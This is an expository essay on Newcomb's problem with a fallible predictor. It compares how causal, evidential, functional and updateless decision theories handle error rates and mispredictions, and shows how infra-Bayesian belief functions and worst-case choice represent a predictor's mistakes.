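# Newcomb-like problems with a fallible predictor: belief functions and the fairness condition

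## Predictors, policies and two meanings of error

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent may take the money from one box or from two, and the boxes' contents depend on an earlier forecast of that choice. Philosophers and computer scientists have since built a family of Newcomb-like problems, in which a predictor, often called Omega, forecasts what the agent will do and sets the payoffs accordingly.

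The arithmetic is easy when the predictor never errs, but real forecasters do err. An agent can represent these errors in its beliefs in more than one way, and the way it picks can change which boxes it should take.

### The opaque and the transparent game

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state the problem with its usual payoffs. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor, whose past forecasts have been right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. The predictor has since left, so nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain.

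| | Forecast: one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast: two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the opaque box is already full or already empty, and in either column taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record. One-boxers nearly always find the million and two-boxers nearly always find the opaque box empty, so the cells worth $0 and $1,001,000 hardly ever come up.

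In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor now puts in the million if and only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw both boxes full. The rule does not depend on what the agent would do if it saw that the million was missing.

In the opaque game the agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor did, so its act fully shows how it chooses. In the transparent game the agent sees whether the box is full before choosing. If it sees an empty box and takes both boxes, its act doesn't show what it would have done had the box been full, which is what the predictor had to forecast. The forecast must therefore concern a policy, a complete rule for what the agent does after every observation it might make. The transparent game has four policies,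 because there are two possible observations and two possible acts after each. The payoffs below assume a predictor that never errs.

| Policy | On seeing full | On seeing empty | What the agent sees | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | one-box | one-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if full | one-box | two-box | full | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | two-box | one-box | empty | $0 |
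| Always two-box | two-box | two-box | empty | $1,000 |

"Always one-box" and "one-box only if full" tie because they differ only when the box is empty, and a perfect predictor never shows an empty box to an agent with either policy. If the predictor sometimes errs, "one-box only if full" does better, because an agent with that policy takes the $1,000 when the box is empty.

The main theories of rational choice give different advice in these games. Followers of causal decision theory compare acts by what they would cause, holding everything else fixed, and so take both boxes in either game. Followers of evidential decision theory compare acts by how good the news of each would be, given what they have already seen. They one-box when the box is opaque and two-box when they see a full one. Followers of functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, ask which output of their own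 decision procedure would have the best results, given that a good predictor's forecast varies with that output. They one-box in the opaque game, and in the transparent game when they see a full box. Followers of updateless decision theory rank whole policies by their value before any observation, then act on the best one whatever they see.

Functional and updateless decision theory overlap a good deal, and Vanessa Kosoy treated them as roughly two names for one idea in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for choice under uncertainty, with Alex Appel (pen name Diffractor). Kosoy used a game called counterfactual mugging to show why it matters to rank policies. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy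 of paying has an expected value of $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying just loses $100, so causal and evidential agents refuse.

### An error rate and a misprediction

The statement that the predictor may be wrong can mean two quite different things, and the opaque box is enough to show both.

Error can be a fact about the predictor, stated as part of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares model it as a separate chance event. The predictor is accurate with probability 0.99, in which case its forecast matches the agent's disposition, and otherwise it forecasts the opposite. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the predictor acts on the wrong forecast, here 0.01. A committed one-boxer then faces a full box with probability 0.99, and a committed two-boxer with probability 0.01. The agent knows these numbers and can use them to calculate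 expected value. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) also treat error this way when they simulate Newcomb's problem. They give their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it has nothing to learn.

The same words can describe a mismatch inside a hypothesis that the agent entertains. Suppose that before choosing, the agent considers two hypotheses. Either the predictor took it for a one-boxer and the box is full, or the predictor took it for a two-boxer and the box is empty. Each hypothesis includes the policy that the predictor assumes the agent will follow. Combining each hypothesis with each of the agent's options gives the four cells of the payoff table again. In the cells worth $1,000,000 and $1,000, the agent follows the assumed policy. In the cells worth $0 and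 $1,001,000 it does not, so those cells are mispredictions. They have no probabilities attached, and they arise because a hypothesis fixes what the predictor assumed while the agent is still deciding what to do.

A nonzero error rate and a misprediction can each occur without the other. An agent certain that ε = 0 can still consider the $1,001,000 cell when it evaluates two-boxing under the hypothesis that the box is full. If instead ε = 0.01, a hypothesis in which the predictor correctly assumes a one-boxing policy contains no misprediction, yet the box is empty one time in a hundred. Both can also occur together. If this predictor mistakes a two-boxer for a one-boxer, the agent finds a full box 99 times in a hundred and an empty one once, as if the predictor had identified the agent correctly.

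Much of the old dispute over Newcomb's problem is implicitly about mispredictions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a causal agent, Carl, with a functional agent, Fiona, who both know that the predictor is right 99% of the time. Carl assigns some probability p to the box being full and keeps p the same whichever act he considers, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. Fiona lets the forecast vary with her decision, so she compares one-boxing when the box is 99% likely to be full with two-boxing when it is 99% likely to be empty. Carl and Fiona agree about ε but disagree about whether the forecast can be held fixed while the choice changes. Yudkowsky and Soares liken Carl's reasoning to imagining that a working calculator gives a wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same. The comparison has force if the predictor models the agent's procedure, but a causal theorist can still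 reply that the box, unlike the sum, has physical contents that no present choice can alter.

### Choosing by the worst case

Since a misprediction comes without a probability, the agent needs a rule of choice that can do without one. Kosoy and Appel use worst-case choice, also called maximin. In place of a single probability distribution the agent holds a set of them, C. For each policy π it finds the lowest expected utility that any member μ of the set gives, and it picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

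max over π of [ min over μ in C of E(U; π, μ) ]

Infra-Bayesian writers give the name Murphy to the imagined adversary who picks the worst member.

Aryal and colleagues offer an example with no predictor in it. An agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, and each pull pays 1 or 0. Lever 1 pays with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, lever 2 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly a hostile one, sets both probabilities afresh before every pull. The lowest expected value is 0.3 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2, so the agent pulls lever 2 and can count on an average of at least 0.4. (The guarantee concerns the average; any single pull may still pay nothing.)

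An agent that works with one precise distribution needs some basis for choosing it. If it starts out convinced that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, it pulls lever 1. If it spreads its belief evenly over the permitted range, it pulls lever 2, as Aryal and colleagues concede, so the two approaches need not disagree. Working with the set spares the agent an assumption that the stated facts do not support. But if the probabilities are in fact 0.7 and 0.4 on every pull, the worst-case agent forgoes 0.3 each time, and no run of successes on lever 1 will make it switch.

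Whether worst-case reasoning gains more than it loses depends on the world. In another simulation by Aryal and colleagues, the lever with the higher reward carried a chance of losing 1,000 in some worlds. They measured regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy. When 99% of worlds had this trap and a Bayesian agent began 99% sure that there was none, its median regret was about 610, against about 10 for the worst-case agent. A Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well as the worst-case agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the worst-case agent's median regret was about 40, against 0.4 for a Bayesian that knew the odds.

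So an agent with a good prior does at least as well in these trials as one with a set, and the case for sets has to rest on situations where no good prior is available. Kosoy argued on AXRP that this is the normal situation. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over precise hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything that might happen. Theorems show that the agent's forecasts will converge on what actually happens if one of these hypotheses is true, but they don't guarantee this if none of them is. An agent can only compute with hypotheses simpler than itself, whereas the world contains the agent and much else.

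A set of probability distributions can leave open whatever the agent cannot model. Kosoy gives the example of an infinite string of bits, where one hypothesis might be that every second bit is zero, with no claim about the rest. The corresponding set contains every distribution that fits, including some that no computer could calculate. The agent can hold many such sets, give each a prior probability in the ordinary way, and learn which of them describe the world. It assumes the worst only about what a given hypothesis leaves open. Sets of probabilities predate infra-Bayesianism and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, have a long history.

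Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of a world too complex to model. If Omega can simulate the agent, the agent cannot also simulate Omega, because an agent that worked out the forecast of its own choice could then do the opposite. This argument seems a little hasty for the textbook puzzle, where the agent needs to know only four payoffs and an error rate. The argument is stronger where the agent must find out for itself how the predictor works.

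Sets alone do not solve Newcomb's problem, however. Suppose the set for the opaque game contains two hypotheses, "full" and "empty". The worst case for one-boxing is $0 and the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000, so the worst-case agent takes both boxes. A one-boxer gets $0 only if the predictor errs, but the agent counts this outcome in full even if everyone agrees that the predictor never errs. The set omits the link between the agent's policy and the predictor's forecast. Infra-Bayesians supply this link with a belief function, which assigns to each policy its own set of possible distributions over outcomes.

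How well this works depends on the game, and *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series on the framework, treats the opaque, transparent and "epsilon-noisy" versions of Newcomb's problem separately. In the opaque game, if the predictor expects an agent to two-box and the agent one-boxes, that choice shows that the forecast was wrong. In the transparent game, suppose an agent would one-box only if the box were full, but the predictor assumes that it always two-boxes. The agent sees an empty box and takes both boxes, as predicted. The forecast was wrong about what the agent would do if it saw a full box, which it never did, and because of that error the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million. Which kinds of error can a belief function contain, and when does a misprediction affect what the agent gets?

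## When the error rate is known

If the agent knows how often the predictor errs, it may not need a belief function. It can use the error rate in an ordinary expected-value calculation and choose the act with the higher value. On this view, a predictor that errs one time in five poses the same problem as one that never errs, only with different numbers.

### The threshold at 0.5005

Write p for the predictor's accuracy, so that p = 1 − ε, and suppose for now that p is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent that follows evidential decision theory reasons that if it one-boxes, the predictor foresaw this with probability p and the opaque box is full. If it two-boxes, it has the $1,000 for certain, and the million is there only if the predictor erred, which has probability 1 − p. The expected values are:

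V(one-box) = 1,000,000 × p

V(two-box) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, that is, when p > 0.5005. A predictor hardly better than a coin toss is enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the threshold stays low even when the prizes are closer in size. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the threshold is 0.55.

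| Accuracy p | One-boxing (evidential) | Two-boxing (evidential) | Two-boxing's lead with the box's contents held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.8 | $800,000 | $201,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The last column gives the causal theorist's result. Like Carl, the causal theorist holds the box's contents fixed, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing at every value of p. The predictor's accuracy still affects how much a causal agent expects to win. At p = 0.99, an agent that knows it will two-box expects only $11,000. *Two-boxing is irrational* uses this low expectation as an objection, arguing that the only aim such an agent can cite is to get more than it would if it one-boxed. A causal theorist will answer that this is the right aim.

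Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement to how each side divides the possible states of the world. If the columns of the payoff table are "predicted one-boxing" and "predicted two-boxing", taking both boxes is better in each. If the columns are "predictor correct" and "predictor mistaken", the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 in the first and $0 in the second, while the two-boxer gets $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. Neither act is better in both of these columns, so the agent has to consider how probable each column is.

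The same four outcomes appear in both tables. The argument for the first table is that nothing the agent does now can affect which column it is in. Schmidtz and Wright retell Nozick's example of Joe, whose father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease has a genetic link to a taste for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic but considers athletics because athletes are less likely to be Stu's children. This would be a silly way to choose a career even if the link were perfect, because Joe's choice cannot change who his father was. A causal theorist likewise sees the move from p = 0.8 to p = 0.99 as a stronger correlation that the agent still cannot use.

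The evidential calculation needs the predictor's accuracy for each choice, not just its overall success rate. Suppose that 99% of people two-box and that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, yet anyone who one-boxes gets nothing. If a is the accuracy for one-boxers and b the accuracy for two-boxers, an evidential agent should one-box only if a + b > 1.001, and this predictor has a = 0 and b = 1. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that a bare statement of high accuracy leaves the problem indeterminate for this reason. Neal stipulates that the two accuracies are equal.

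### From almost certain to certain

Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, did not expect people's opinions to divide at 0.5005. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and he thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal thinks he was mistaken about 0.6, and recounts a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices. They said that 92% of those who took one box had found the large prize, against 17% of those who took both. 65% of the participants took one box. The result suggests that many people will one-box even when the predictor is well short of near-certain to be right. However, it is weak evidence about anyone's choice over a million dollars, because the program did not exist and the stakes were around a dollar. The experiment also did not test an accuracy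 as low as 0.6.

Nozick also considered a predictor that is certain to be correct. In this case, it seems natural to decide by simply comparing the million dollars from one-boxing with the thousand from two-boxing. He asked, but did not answer, whether someone who would take both boxes if the predictor erred once in 20 billion cases could want to take only one if it never erred.

Some people change sides when the predictor becomes infallible. A writer on the economics site Econlib would take both boxes against a psychologist who is 99.999% accurate but one box against a predictor who is 100% accurate. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, where "infallible" means certainly and actually correct. He grants that the thought is attractive, but argues that it reflects a well-documented cognitive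 illusion.

The illusion is probably the certainty effect, judging by the works Ahmed cites, which include a 1953 paper by Maurice Allais and a 1981 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The certainty effect is people's tendency to give extra weight to the step from "very likely" to "certain". For example, many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but also prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every probability divided by four, so no consistent way of valuing the money can support both preferences.

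It's hard to defend switching from two-boxing to one-boxing only when the predictor is infallible, as a mixed case shows. Suppose an agent one-boxes against an infallible predictor but two-boxes against one that is right 99.999% of the time. A machine now picks the predictor at random, without telling the agent which it picked. With probability 0.99999 it picks one that is always right, and otherwise it picks one that is always wrong. If the agent compares the acts as it does against an infallible predictor, it gains $999,000 by one-boxing when the predictor is always right and loses $1,001,000 when the predictor is always wrong, so one-boxing leads by about $998,980 on average. Yet the overall accuracy is 99.999%, and at that accuracy the agent two-boxes. To defend both choices, it would have to say that a tiny chance of error changes the kind of reasoning that applies, not just the numbers.

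Any of the four outcomes can occur if the predictor can err, but an agent that knows the predictor is right can rule out the two in which the prediction is wrong. In that case, the dominance argument implies that a one-boxer could have had $1,001,000, even though the agent is certain that nobody gets that amount.

Boris Kment's *Decision, causality, and predetermination* offers a principle that would justify the complaint. Kment holds that an agent should judge an option by what happens in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything the decision does not affect stays as it actually is, and should assume that such worlds exist. Suppose the unaffected facts include both the forecast and something that guarantees it is right, such as the laws of nature and the agent's earlier state. Then no such world combines two-boxing with a forecast of one-boxing. To evaluate two-boxing, the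 agent must assume a forecast of two-boxing and an empty box, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If nothing guarantees the forecast or settles the choice in advance, either act is compatible with either forecast and the dominance argument works again.

Kment's principle is a good reason to treat some predictors differently, but it distinguishes them by whether something outside the agent's influence settles the agent's choice, not by whether p = 1. A predictor might be right every time by luck, and one that is right only 90% of the time might be predicting people whose choices were all settled long ago. Ahmed's claim concerns a predictor that is in fact always correct, which does not imply that it could not have been wrong, so Kment's principle does not refute him on this narrow point.

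The same issue comes up in a wider debate about agents that foresee the consequences of their choices. David Lewis, himself a causal theorist, thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and others have proposed amending causal decision theory for these cases alone. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and foreknowledge*, replies that they pose no new problems for the theory. Gallow attributes some of the supposed problems to theories of subjunctive supposition, which concern what would happen if things were otherwise. That seems right for the infallible predictor. An agent facing a full box can be sure that if it takes both boxes it will get $1,000, and can also hold that if it were to take both it would get $1,001,000. The dispute is over which of these conditionals should guide its choice, and it also arises at p = 0.99.

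Extremely high accuracy can still be relevant as evidence of how the predictor works. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew their choice did not affect the contents, but only one if they could not rule out an influence. Let c be the probability that the choice determines what is in the opaque box. If it does, one-boxing yields $999,000 more than two-boxing, and if it does not, $1,000 less. A causal agent should therefore one-box once c exceeds 0.001. A long enough run of perfect forecasts might well raise c above that threshold, so the Econlib writer's intuition has some merit, even if it puts the change in the wrong place.

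Neal gives a more definite version, arguing that a predictor could come close to perfection only by simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. If the simulation is itself conscious, an agent deciding what to do cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its decision causes the million to go into the box. Neal concludes that even causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing, although he favours two-boxing against any predictor that works by ordinary means. He doesn't discuss p = 1 because he doesn't see how anyone could be absolutely certain that a predictor was perfect.

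### Where the errors come from

Two predictors can be equally accurate and still call for different choices. One might predict everyone correctly, only for a random device to reverse 5% of its forecasts. Another might always be right about nine people in ten and guess the tenth by tossing a coin. Both are right 95% of the time. An agent that knows only this figure would calculate the same evidential expected payoffs against either predictor, $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking two.

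If the agent learns that it belongs to the unreadable tenth, its p against the second predictor is 0.5, just under the threshold. Two-boxing then has the higher expected value even for an evidential theorist, $501,000 compared with $500,000. Self-knowledge doesn't help against the first predictor, because the random device does not depend on anything about the agent.

Two of Neal's thirteen conditions for a valid Newcomb problem deal with accuracy. The first is the stipulation that the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, as an outside observer would measure it. The second is that, given either act, nothing the agent knows should rationally change its probability that the forecast is correct. This includes private facts, such as having hated a course in decision theory, and even how its deliberation is going. The predictor with the random device meets this second condition,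 but the one with the unreadable tenth fails it for any agent that knows which group it is in.

Neal's main example is a story from *The philosopher's paradox* by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), who favour one-boxing. An oracle named Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a philosophy graduate student only one question, whether she studies philosophy. The student takes both boxes and wins only $1,000. Neal points out that she knows nearly all philosophy students two-box, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Cassandra's 99% accuracy rate does not apply to her, and taking the $1,000 is sensible.

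In Neal's next version of the story, the student has recently taken up philosophy after a career in military intelligence and has no idea what her classmates think. She can no longer deduce what is in the box. But she may suspect that Cassandra is less skilled at predicting former intelligence officers than other philosophy students, so she may again doubt that the 99% accuracy applies to her. This doubt is harder to sustain when the predictor is more accurate. An agent might believe that it is among the 10% whom a 90% predictor gets wrong, but it would take some vanity to believe that it is the one in ten thousand whom a far more accurate predictor gets wrong.

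One of Neal's worked examples shows how far an overall rate can be from the rate that applies to an informed agent. Four-fifths of the population belong to a category in which 5% of people one-box, and the rest to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor goes by the majority in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To equalise these figures, it forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and a random 13.9% of the first, so that it correctly predicts 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers.

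An evidential agent that knows only that the predictor is 77% accurate expects $770,000 from taking one box and $231,000 from taking both, so it takes one. If it also learns which category it is in and how the predictor treats that category, it should take both boxes under either evidential or causal decision theory, even though the predictor's overall accuracy hasn't changed. In the second category, it knows that the box is full. In the first, it knows that the box is full with probability 0.139 whatever it does, so it expects $139,000 from taking one box and $140,000 from taking both.

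The uninformed agent knows that it would two-box on learning either answer, which may look like an argument for two-boxing in general. Neal hopes that concrete detail of this kind will persuade readers to take both boxes. Evidential theorists can reply that until the agent learns its category, its choice is evidence about which category it is in, and so about what the box contains.

A predictor can avoid the problem of exceptional people by basing its prediction on the agent's own past behavior. Wolfgang Schwarz describes such a case in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*. The agent takes a pill that stops it from forming memories for a few minutes, then chooses between the boxes. The next day it takes the pill and chooses again, and the contents of the opaque box depend on its choice the day before. The agent can't claim that its unusual background makes it an exception, because it had the same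 background when it made the first choice.

Evidential theorists have themselves appealed to self-knowledge, in the tickle defence. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is a sign of the gene. The defence is that anyone who notices the desire already has evidence of the gene, and the act of smoking adds nothing to it. Likewise, if a predictor goes by people's first inclinations, an agent that notices its own inclination has learned what the forecast probably was, and its final choice tells it nothing more. Schwarz objects that a rational agent need not know its own desires. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that suitable models of deliberation do break the correlation between act and state. If so, the stated error rate may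 no longer apply to an agent that deliberates enough.

### What the predictor knows that the agent does not

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, makes this dependence exact. In Hoang's version the predictor, Omega, has all of the agent's data and more besides. From these it works out a probability ω that the agent will one-box, and it then tosses a biased coin that puts the million in the opaque box with probability ω. The agent is unsure of its own choice and has some opinion about how much Omega's extra data reveal. It compares the expected reward given each act:

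V(one-box) = 1,000,000 × E(ω | one-box)

V(two-box) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × E(ω | two-box)

One-boxing is better if the first expectation of ω exceeds the second by more than 0.001. Let m be the agent's own probability that it will one-box. Since Omega starts from everything the agent knows, the agent's average expectation of ω must be m, and the laws of probability then fix the gap:

E(ω | one-box) − E(ω | two-box) = Var(ω) / (m(1 − m))

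The variance of ω measures how far the agent expects the extra data to move Omega's estimate from the agent's. If Omega knows nothing more than the agent, ω is certain to equal m, the gap is zero, and two-boxing is $1,000 better. If Omega knows the choice exactly, ω is either 1 or 0, the gap is 1, and one-boxing is $999,000 better. Hoang reports these two extremes.

Omega needs to know only slightly more than the agent does for one-boxing to become the better choice. Suppose the agent gives itself an even chance of one-boxing and thinks Omega's estimate is equally likely to be 0.49 or 0.51. The gap is then 0.0004, and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, $500,800 against $500,200. If the estimates are 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is 0.04, and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, $520,000 against $481,000. A causal theorist would reject this comparison, because Hoang conditions on the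 act as an evidential theorist does. Still, the formula shows that the accuracy in the evidential calculation depends on what Omega knows relative to what the agent knows. If the agent learns about itself while Omega learns nothing, the accuracy it should use falls.

All of these calculations assume that the agent trusts a figure for the predictor's accuracy. Hoang's agent has a prior over Omega's data, and Neal requires evidence for the accuracy so strong that the agent ignores the possibility that the figure is wrong. Such evidence is hard to produce, because people will not behave as they would in a real Newcomb problem until they believe the predictor is accurate. Neal's predictor therefore has to begin with sham trials and bribed witnesses. The accuracy can also depend on what people believe it to be. A predictor with an advertised accuracy of 0.7 might achieve only 0.65, and if 0.65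 were advertised instead, it might achieve only 0.6. Neal thinks it quite likely that the actual accuracy would match the advertised one at some rate above 0.5005, but he regards this as an empirical question.

An agent that is uncertain about p can still use the evidential calculation if it can assign probabilities to the possible values. The expected values are linear in p, so an agent that thinks 0.6 and 0.9 equally likely can use their average, 0.75, and one-box. An agent with no basis for assigning probabilities cannot take an average. If it knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the threshold falls inside that range, and the evidential calculation does not determine how many boxes to take.

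## Putting a predictor's mistakes into a belief function

An agent that knows only that the predictor's accuracy lies between 0.4 and 0.9 can choose by comparing worst cases. If it one-boxes, its lowest expected payoff is $400,000, which occurs when the accuracy is 0.4. If it two-boxes, its lowest expected payoff is $101,000, which occurs when the accuracy is 0.9. It therefore takes one box. To make this comparison, the agent needs a separate range of prospects for each choice, and a belief function records those ranges.

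### What a belief function contains

A belief function gives each policy its own set of possible distributions over outcomes. (Dempster–Shafer theory, another approach to uncertain evidence, uses the same term for something else.)

Kosoy and Appel's formal version attaches two numbers to each distribution. A belief function Θ assigns to every policy π a non-empty set Θ(π), whose members have the form (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over the histories that π can lead to, a history being a sequence of acts and observations. The weight λ and the constant b are numbers that cannot be negative. If U is the agent's utility, a member is worth

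λ × E(U; μ) + b

and the agent picks the policy whose least valuable member is worth the most:

max over π of [ min over (λμ, b) in Θ(π) of ( λ × E(U; μ) + b ) ]

Before the agent observes anything, it can usually set every weight to 1 and every constant to 0. The rule is then ordinary worst-case choice, except that each policy has its own set. An observation scales each weight by the probability that its distribution gave the observation, and adds to the constant the expected value of the branches now ruled out. Aryal and colleagues describe the constant as value that the observation has already settled.

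Counterfactual mugging illustrates both numbers. Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for the $100. The heads branch keeps a weight of 0.5. The constant is the tails branch's contribution to expected value, which is 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 for a policy of paying and zero for a policy of refusing. Paying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $500,000 = $499,950 and refusing is worth nothing, the same as before the toss. A causal theorist will object that the $500,000 belongs to a branch that did not happen, and the mathematics does not refute this. Kosoy and Appel include the constant because they want an agent's later choices to agree with the plan it would have made at the start.

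A worst-case agent needs the constant even when there is no predictor. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails" without knowing which of two games it is in. In the copying game, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reversing game, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the copying game and 0.75 in the reversing game. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 and 0.25 respectively. Always saying "tails" has the better worst case, so the agent plans to do that.

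Now the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. If it keeps the constants, 0.5 for the copying game and 0.25 for the reversing game, "heads" is worth 1 in the copying game and 0.25 in the reversing game, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. It says "tails", as planned. The weights also preserve information when the members of a set disagree about how likely the observation was. If one distribution gave it a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, an agent that rescaled both to 1 would lose the fifty-fold difference in how well they had predicted it.

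Kosoy and Appel also impose some technical conditions. Each set must contain the limits and mixtures of its members, and anything at least as good as an existing member under every utility function. These additions don't change the worst case. The weights and constants must stay within fixed bounds, and the belief function must have a standard scale. The set it assigns to an unfinished policy, such as one that covers only the first ten rounds of a game, must be consistent with the sets it assigns to the complete policies that extend it. The remaining substantive condition is a form of continuity, which limits how far ahead a predictor can look.

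### A known rate, a range, and no limit

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* describes the opaque game with a perfect predictor. One-boxing always yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing always yields $1,000. The $1,001,000 outcome never occurs, so the agent does not need to assign it a utility. The belief function gives each policy a single distribution, with weight 1 and constant 0.

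A known error rate ε changes the probabilities in those distributions. One-boxing now leads to $1,000,000 with probability 1 − ε and to nothing with probability ε. Two-boxing leads to $1,000 with probability 1 − ε and to $1,001,000 with probability ε. Each set still has only one member, so the agent compares expected values without having to look for a worst case. At ε = 0.01, the expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as in the evidential calculation. The agent one-boxes as long as the predictor's accuracy, 1 − ε, is above 0.5005.

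Each policy has its own distribution, so the predictor's accuracy can differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. In a noisy version of the transparent game, *Formalizing Newcombian problems* assumes a predictor that errs in only one direction, sometimes putting the million in the box for an agent that would take both boxes on seeing it full. If the predictor in the opaque game made this kind of error with probability ε, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing would be worth $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000, so one-boxing would be worth more as long as ε was below 0.999.

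Causal and evidential theorists can both use the belief function, so it does not settle the dispute between them. A causal theorist would give both policies the same probability of a full box.

Suppose next that the agent knows only that the error rate is somewhere between 0 and some limit e. Each policy now has a set of distributions, one for every rate in the range. The expected value changes in a straight line as the rate changes, so only the two ends of the range can give the worst case. Aryal and colleagues exploit the same fact in their program, which stores only the corner points of each set. The worst case for one-boxing is the highest error rate, which leaves (1 − e) × $1,000,000. The worst case for two-boxing is an error rate of zero, which leaves $1,000. One-boxing wins if

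(1 − e) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, that is, if e < 0.999

| Limit e | One-boxing at worst | Two-boxing at worst | Choice if the rate is anywhere from 0 to e | Choice if the rate is exactly e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $990,000 | $1,000 | one box | one box |
| 0.4 | $600,000 | $1,000 | one box | one box |
| 0.6 | $400,000 | $1,000 | one box | both boxes |
| 0.9 | $100,000 | $1,000 | one box | both boxes |
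| 0.999 | $1,000 | $1,000 | tie | both boxes |
| 1 | $0 | $1,000 | both boxes | both boxes |

A pessimistic agent one-boxes against a predictor that may be wrong 90% of the time but may also be accurate. A two-boxer gets the million only if the predictor is wrong, so its worst case is an accurate predictor, and the possibility of frequent errors does not raise its guaranteed $1,000. An agent sure that the error rate is exactly 0.9 can rule out an accurate predictor, so two-boxing is worth $901,000 to it and it takes both boxes.

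The worst-case agent therefore judges its two policies against two different predictors. Other ways of handling the same range lead to the same choice, even though this comparison may seem unfair to two-boxing. An agent that spreads its belief evenly between 0 and e would use the average rate, e/2. It would one-box if e/2 is below 0.4995, which again means that e is below 0.999. An agent that minimizes its greatest possible regret would switch at the same point. The threshold is lenient mainly because the range extends down to zero, rather than because the agent is pessimistic.

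The rules lead to different choices when the agent has some idea of where in the range the error rate lies. If e is 0.9 but the evidence strongly suggests a rate near 0.8, an agent that uses this evidence will take both boxes and expect about $801,000. The worst-case agent will still take one box and expect about $200,000. Taking one box guarantees an expected payoff of at least $100,000, but that guarantee is of little value to an agent with good reason to think the predictor is usually wrong, so such an agent should use a narrower range.

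If nothing limits the mistakes, e is 1. One-boxing may then yield nothing, while two-boxing yields at least $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. This is the same result as for the agent that held two hypotheses, "full" and "empty", and let Murphy choose between them. The belief function has a separate set for each policy, but each set includes both a full box and an empty one, so the agent can no longer infer anything about the contents from its choice. Adding a perfect predictor to the list of possibilities would not change this, because it gives a one-boxer a full box and a two-boxer an empty one, and the sets already include both outcomes.

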